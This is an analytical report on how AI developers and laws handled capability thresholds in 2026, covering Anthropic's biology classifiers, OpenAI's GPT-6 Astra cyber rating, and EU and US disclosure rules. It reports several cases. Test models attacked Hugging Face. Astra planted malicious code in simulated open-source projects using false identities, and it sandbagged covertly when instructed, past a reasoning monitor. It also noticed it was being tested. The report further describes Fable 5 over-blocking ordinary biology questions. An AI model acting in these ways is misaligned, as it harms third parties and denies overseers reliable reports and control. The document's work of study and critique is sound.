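Until June, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it extended the classifiers to most of biology and chemistry, although it had just concluded that the model was below CB-2. Its stated reasons were that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and that models were now better at real scientific tasks. A narrow filter would miss many dangerous requests in such research because they look much like ordinary ones.

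People had already tried to misuse weaker models in this way. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. According to WDBO (2026), the cases include attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

The wider classifiers do not protect against theft of the model's weights. CB-2 concerns groups with money and expertise, including states that could try to steal the weights and run Mythos 5 without classifiers. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which does not cover states that target the company specifically. It acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities this way. It also said that it saw no sign of states prioritizing this, that the risk was no higher than for other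 models on the market, and that it was working on better protection. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

Anthropic strengthened the safeguard it could switch on in June, while the one that matters most against a state was still unfinished. That is better than strengthening neither, but the precaution protects mainly against people who would use Fable 5 as customers, and much less against the best-resourced teams in the definition.

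### Objections to the judgment

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but they objected that this conclusion depends too much on a few people. Three chemists rated the model, and five biologists took part in the rice exercise. If Anthropic applied its April rule to the chemists alone, all three would have to call the model world-leading before their ratings counted as a sign of CB-2. Tests like these also take weeks to organise, and Anthropic added no new automated tests for CB-2 between June and September.

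Anthropic may also have underestimated the models on the RNA test. The human specialists had two to three hours, while the models had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Those tokens cost at most $50 at Fable 5's launch price, probably far less than the specialists' time, and a serious attacker would spend more. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a second version of the test, which gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. The two versions differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra computing.

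Anthropic reported no outside review of its CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1, whereas METR examined Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. Outside companies ran or graded some of the biology tests, but the final judgment also relied on confidential evidence and a good deal of interpretation. An independent opinion would be most useful on that final judgment.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says the automated tests are necessary but not sufficient, which is why it relies on experts. It also says it sometimes skips the most expensive trials for models that do not advance the frontier. It argues that short tests tend to overstate a model's abilities, because companies choose them to bring out particular abilities, while in real research even scientists who know the models well struggle to get the best from them. That is a fair reason to discount high scores, but it would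 apply equally to a model that had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic would need to say what evidence could outweigh this reason.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* attributes the difficulty to how CB-2 is defined. Because nobody can ethically run the full experiment, all the evidence concerns parts of the process. A company needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has reached CB-2, but one missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. This favours a finding of "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

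The essay proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 and adding warning levels between them, each tied to something a company can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task with the model or how often a person has to correct it. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers each new safeguard. Partial evidence would then be a reason to act, and a company that chose not to would have to explain why.

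Anthropic's tests could supply such levels. In April, the company could have announced that it would extend its classifiers to research biology if generalists matched specialists in an exercise like the one on rice. Mythos 5 would have met that condition in June. Anthropic would then have taken the same step it actually took, but outsiders would have known in advance when to expect it and could have complained if the company did not act. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are similar, but they do not commit the company to a particular safeguard.

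A trigger based on six teams would sometimes go off by chance, and a false alarm could block research for months. Larger trials would help, as would requiring two different tests to agree. Companies could also redraw a warning level as easily as Anthropic redrew CB-2. Mowshowitz expects them to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act anyway when a model is plainly risky but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. If that continues, warning levels would mainly add predictability. They would matter much more if a company under commercial pressure began making bad decisions.

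### Blocked biology questions and the August correction

Fable 5 at first rerouted almost every question about biology, including questions from patients trying to understand a lab result and students learning the basics. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules for what should be blocked, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier.

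Anthropic said it knew the first version would frustrate people. Holding Fable 5 back for weeks or months until a more precise classifier was ready would have denied the model to everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. Since the better classifier took about two months, releasing the model first seems reasonable. Biologists lost little, because Opus 4.8 still answered their questions and a delay would have kept Fable 5 from them too.

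The correction did not help professional researchers much. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for drug development. Biologists who need those abilities have to apply for vetted access. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but did not publish how often it misses such requests. Outsiders therefore know how much less it blocks, but they can't tell whether it also misses dangerous requests more often.

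### Eleven months without classifiers on contractor traffic

A week after the correction, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious fault. From May 2025, when it first switched on ASL-3 for Opus 4, until April 2026, its biological classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

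Many of the outside firms that hired these contractors had no screening that could stop even the amateurs CB-1 describes. Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job as a red-teamer. Such a person would not have needed a universal jailbreak for eleven months.

Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from organised red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

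That conclusion is probably right, but the check was weakest among red-teamers, where an attacker would most likely have been, because a malicious red-teamer's requests would look like part of the job. If the 30 conversations that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, and only one of the 378 was malicious, staff had an 8% chance of reading it. Someone who needed sustained help would have had more such conversations, and with ten, the chance that staff read at least one rises to about 57%. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days.

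The discovery led Anthropic to revise its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because the original rating had not considered the contractor platforms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic added that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it did not know about. A developer that applies safeguards early should therefore list every way people can reach the model, including through contractors and its own staff, and send test requests through each one. The bounty schemes and jailbreak tests of 2025 measured how well the classifiers worked when they were running, so they could not have revealed that the classifiers were off on some platforms.

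Limited access had a similar weakness. In April, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, with no biological classifiers to block their requests. They took no weights or customer data. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning what had happened, but it found out through an outside tip.

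## OpenAI and Astra, August to September 2026: disclosure, a partial pause and release

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although its safety framework did not require it to. OpenAI had a rule for such a model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development, and that it was pausing part of the work. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then OpenAI had rated it Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in any area, and had limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

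### From the first finding to release

In July, according to Fortune (2026), AI models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its security when the results for Astra came in. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. (It later gave the date as 7 August.)

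| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI restricts research and training after the Hugging Face incident |
| 6 August | It concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | It tells the public and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls |
| 18 August | It reports that its largest training run is on hold and that many tasks remain paused |
| 28 August | It restarts the large training run |
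| 1 September | It concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra and the system card |

On 7 August, OpenAI listed the controls it now required for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It paused internal activities that did not yet have them in place. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, in training, tests and ordinary work, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

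### Two reasons for slowing down

Press accounts have conflated two sets of restrictions. For example, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* presented a two-week pause in training as a response to the evidence about Astra. OpenAI had encouraged this reading on 18 August, when it gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as its reasons for slowing down. It stated more clearly in its 1 September post that the two-week pause followed the incident.

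| Restriction | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop to research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI approved tasks one by one |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Began after the incident; OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
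| Pause in Astra work without stricter controls | Astra finding | Tasks resumed once they met the controls |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Astra finding | Still in force at release |

OpenAI therefore ordered the broadest pause because of an accident, and would probably have done so even if Astra had tested well below the threshold. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, members of its technical staff had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The framework explains the public warning and the controls specific to Astra, but not the two weeks without reinforcement learning.

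The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's safeguards for models below the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model to reach that threshold, which alerted OpenAI to the danger, but weaker models had already broken into another company's systems. In February, OpenAI had decided that its rule on safeguards for internal use of High cyber models applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. On 18 August, it acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

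### The evidence for the Critical rating

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

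OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because information about the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

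OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used much less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

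Other tests also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest group of those attacks | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
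| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The expert assessments came closest to the first condition. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting with only an ordinary user's access.

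In tests by Irregular, the outside security company that had tested earlier OpenAI models, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts may have got further than Irregular because the two teams gave the model different amounts of time and computing.

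On a strict reading, this evidence may not satisfy the first condition, because two hardened targets are not "many" and OpenAI published no count of successful attacks at each level of severity. OpenAI could have cited these doubts to keep Astra at High, but it said outright that the model met the threshold, which it had not done for its first High models in biology or cybersecurity. This was the more cautious choice, and later tests in Britain supported it.

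The finding on Astra came six months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so the company had at most six months after reaching the High threshold to prepare for the Critical one.

### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI's first safeguard against misuse was training Astra to refuse prohibited requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to get prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not include the classifiers that screen the model's answers in ordinary use.

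The improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it. Automated attackers had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to score low. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had used to produce training data, and the other half came from one that it had kept out of training. Separate scores for the two halves would show how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

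A 91.5% refusal rate would also be too low as the only defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check for signs of harmful content inside the model as it writes, a second model that reviews suspicious answers, and stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky. Four private red-teaming companies tested the combined system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added measures against them before release.

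Staged access was the other main safeguard. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted security workers. In tests where Astra was asked to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, it completed 2.4% of requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, so most of this ability is unavailable in the public version. Criminals therefore have a strong incentive to steal or fake a vetted account, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

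The restrictions also affect defenders, who often have to demonstrate a flaw before anyone will fix it. OpenAI acknowledged in a press briefing that its safeguards would block some legitimate work, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards could also interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

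### Safeguards against the model itself

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It encrypted the model's weights, tested each version's alignment before allowing internal use, and at first limited who could use new versions. Its main addition was a system that monitors the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

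OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The estimate does not include the staff time needed to rebuild research systems or the research that OpenAI delayed, which it called a "great cost" without giving an amount.

When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The model could therefore continue for about an hour. Astra needed 12 hours to break the operating system, but a model that already has a working attack could do considerable damage in an hour.

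OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment by giving it extremely difficult hacking exercises and planting easier targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in about 55% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after the incident and did not train Astra on it. On 9 September, however, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

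Britain's AISI had already found that Astra sometimes tried to insert malicious code into outside open-source projects and created false identities to win their developers' trust. This happened in simulated exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra could not reach any real systems. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited using it.

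AISI reported on 28 September that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gave a higher rate than the 12% in OpenAI's system card. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it might behave better on real systems, but AISI had not yet established whether its suspicions affected what it did. A clearer instruction had a large effect, which suggests that telling an agent explicitly what it may not touch is a simple and useful precaution.

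### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI expanded its monitoring of chains of thought just as they were becoming less informative. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take less than four minutes.

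OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This weakness affects capability thresholds because OpenAI relied on test scores to place Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and those scores are unreliable if a model can hide its ability. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had done so without being instructed to. Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the planted targets, but a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. For its next models, OpenAI will need a way to detect deliberate underperformance that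 does not depend on what the model writes about its own reasoning.

### What the British tests added in December

On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests of Astra and its successor on a simulated company network. AISI built the network over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

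| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are relevant mainly to the second condition, because the models received a general goal and devised their own way of attacking a protected network.

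The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's would be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main limitations: nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

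The repeated successes show that the models are reliable on this network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, so its true success rate there is probably at least 76%. But every run used the same network, so the results don't show how many other networks the models could break into.

AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Its results therefore support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical, but not OpenAI's judgment that the public version was safe to release. The results also came almost three months after that release. OpenAI did at least arrange for a government test of the successor's hacking ability before launch, and AISI tested that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November.

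### Did the framework work?

The speed of the disclosure is the best argument that having a defined threshold made a difference. OpenAI had defined Critical before it built Astra, and it told the public within a day of recognising that the model might qualify. Outsiders learned of the finding while the company was still investigating, almost four weeks before they could use the model. Without a named threshold, OpenAI could have described the same results as an impressive score and not mentioned the risk until launch.

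The finding also led OpenAI to slow Astra down. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI did so on its own, less than six months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because competitors might continue. A limited pause was manageable for OpenAI because it could keep training and testing wherever its controls were ready.

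That flexibility is also the main reason for doubt. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, so it could pause some activities and continue others. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A developer that announces both conclusions together never has to halt development completely under such a rule.

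This may have been the right outcome. Stopping all work on Astra would have stopped the tests and alignment research needed to make it safer, and OpenAI gave such work priority when it moved tasks to the new systems. But OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that the current version was Critical. It had set new safety requirements for that run, but outsiders could not check whether the run met them.

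The standard for release was less precise than the threshold. OpenAI had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase it also used to describe the safeguards in its framework generally. It did not say in advance how many jailbreaks it would tolerate, how often its monitors could miss an attack, or how quickly staff had to stop one. The system card reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts, but readers cannot tell whether a rate of 85% would have prevented the release.

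OpenAI also judged its own compliance, using an internal safeguards report that the public saw only in summary. OpenAI has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could have let an independent reviewer read the full report and publish a conclusion.

Outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a nearly finished version. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo said that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra would evade monitoring while working as an agent.

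These limitations are a stronger objection than the 27 days alone. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards since February, so it did not have to build them all in August. Because it had never announced a release date for Astra, outsiders cannot tell how long the finding delayed the launch. A few more weeks would have given Apollo and AISI time for fuller tests of the safeguards OpenAI had just added, and competitors were unlikely to gain much in that time.

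The framework therefore worked better for recognising and announcing a danger than for deciding when the danger was under control. The partial release also reduced the risk from this weak standard. If the safeguards had failed after launch, OpenAI could have restricted the model further, though it could not have undone a successful attack.

### Revising the framework after its first real test

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It was still using the Critical threshold when it released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

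The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to revise the rules, because it happened in an internal test involving models below Critical. A revised framework could require monitoring and isolation for any model that can hack and use tools, whatever its rating. It could also make the duties OpenAI accepted on 7 August apply automatically whenever OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

A company that rewrites its framework soon after a model reaches the framework's highest level could also make the rules easier to meet. As with the definitions that Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed, outsiders could judge the effect only if OpenAI published assessments of Astra under both the old and new versions. OpenAI could also set measurable conditions for releasing the next Critical model before it starts testing that model, such as a minimum period for outside testing and a maximum time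 to stop an unauthorised action.

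## What law and governments require before a threshold is crossed

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws requires a company to tell the public that a model is nearing a capability threshold. OpenAI told the public about Astra under its own framework, within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

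Most duties under these laws begin when a developer releases a model or when something goes wrong. Duties that apply earlier mainly concern the size of a training run, the company's written policies and the risks of using models inside the company. The EU comes closest to an early warning system, because developers that sign its code of practice agree to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger and to give that forecast to a regulator.

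| | Before release | At release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice of large training runs; framework with forecasts; tests during development | Report to the regulator | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework; summaries of risk from internal use | Published report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
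| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Published report | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### Notice of large training runs in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models that could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the criterion is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

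That moment can come before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer usually knows in advance how large a run will be. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it.

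This is the only forward-looking duty in the three laws with a fixed deadline, but the notice contains little information about how dangerous the model is. The Commission may receive it months before anyone tests the model on biology, and two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might meet the criterion within a few years.

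### Forecasts, margins and reports under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the most detailed rules on what a developer should do before a model crosses a threshold.

A signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" (capability thresholds) for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would require. Anthropic dropped a similar promise of its own in March 2025.

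The framework must then include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" having a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. These estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions, and the company must explain its assumptions. OpenAI's public warnings in 2025 contained no dates or probabilities, so a forecast that follows the code would be much more useful.

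When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so each company has to work it out, for instance with arithmetic like that for Google DeepMind's alerts.

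Testing must also begin before release. Signatories run lighter tests throughout development, at points they define in advance by time, training compute or stage of development. They carry out a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market.

Under the code's strongest provision, signatories may go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the risks "are reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable", they must act before proceeding. They may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again. The code therefore requires companies to prepare before a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI also promises this in its framework, while Anthropic guarantees it only in part. However, the code does not define "soon", and each company applies its own test of what is acceptable.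 A model can reach a risk tier without the company breaching the code if the safeguards are good enough.

The regulator is the AI Office, a department of the Commission. It must receive three kinds of document.

- The framework and any update, without redactions, within five business days after the company has approved it.
- A Model Report by the day of release. It must justify the decision to proceed, describe the safety margins and state what would undermine the justification. It must also describe how models planned for the next six months may differ in ability. The company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report.
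- An updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The five-day limit starts only when the company approves the update, so it is less strict than it looks. A company that learns its forecast is wrong must revise the framework "as appropriate", and "without undue delay" once it has completed a formal assessment. If approval takes six weeks, the regulator may not learn of the new forecast until after the model has crossed the threshold.

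The code also exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but each stronger open-weight release removes a legal reason for other companies to protect their weaker models.

Following the code doesn't guarantee safety. METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the code and partly on California's law, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

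### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million once they have started such a training run.

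These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They set their own capability thresholds, but the framework has to describe how they do so, what safeguards they apply, and how they review the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover how they protect unreleased weights and the danger of a model evading control during internal use.

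The duty to follow the framework makes a company's voluntary promises binding. If a company writes that it will tell the state whenever a model reaches an alert threshold and then fails to do so, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework at any time, as long as they publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic's late change to its security standard in May 2025 would probably have satisfied this rule, because the company published its reasons.

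Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This summary is the state's best chance of learning about a dangerous model before its release, but it covers only internal use, so it may omit a finding that the model could help outsiders make a weapon.

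Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It does not cover a test score near a threshold.

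SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

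This protection could encourage an employee to give a warning that the company has no duty to give. It covers only disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, so an engineer who went to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Among other changes, it defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

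The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same compute and revenue limits as SB 53 and lists nearly the same topics for the framework. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. The new office that will run the law must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, whereas California lets the developer choose. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

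Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so filing it is not like obtaining a licence. The final law dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

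Neither state requires a company to disclose that it expects to cross a threshold, but both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knows a model is a month from a biological threshold can therefore stay silent, but it would risk a penalty if it told the public that it saw no such danger.

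Illinois may go somewhat further. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, describes an Illinois law that explicitly includes development among its triggers, but it finds that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws take effect at deployment.

### What one developer would have to report

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue develops a model in California and New York, sells its models in Europe and has signed the code. On Monday 4 January 2027, the company starts a training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations. On Monday 1 March, tests suggest that the unreleased model may reach the company's CBRN threshold in about a month. Staff already use the model, and the company plans to release it on 3 May. The company sent its most recent internal-use summaries on 29 January.

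| Who must be told | What the company must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Notice that the model will meet the compute criterion | 18 January at the latest |
| EU AI Office | Updated framework, if the finding makes the old forecast wrong | Five business days after the company approves it |
| California and New York | Summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use | 29 April, on a three-month schedule |
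| The public, under both state laws | Any material change to the framework, with reasons | 30 days after the change |
| The public, under both state laws | Report summarising the risk assessments and their results | 3 May |
| EU AI Office | Model Report | 3 May, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

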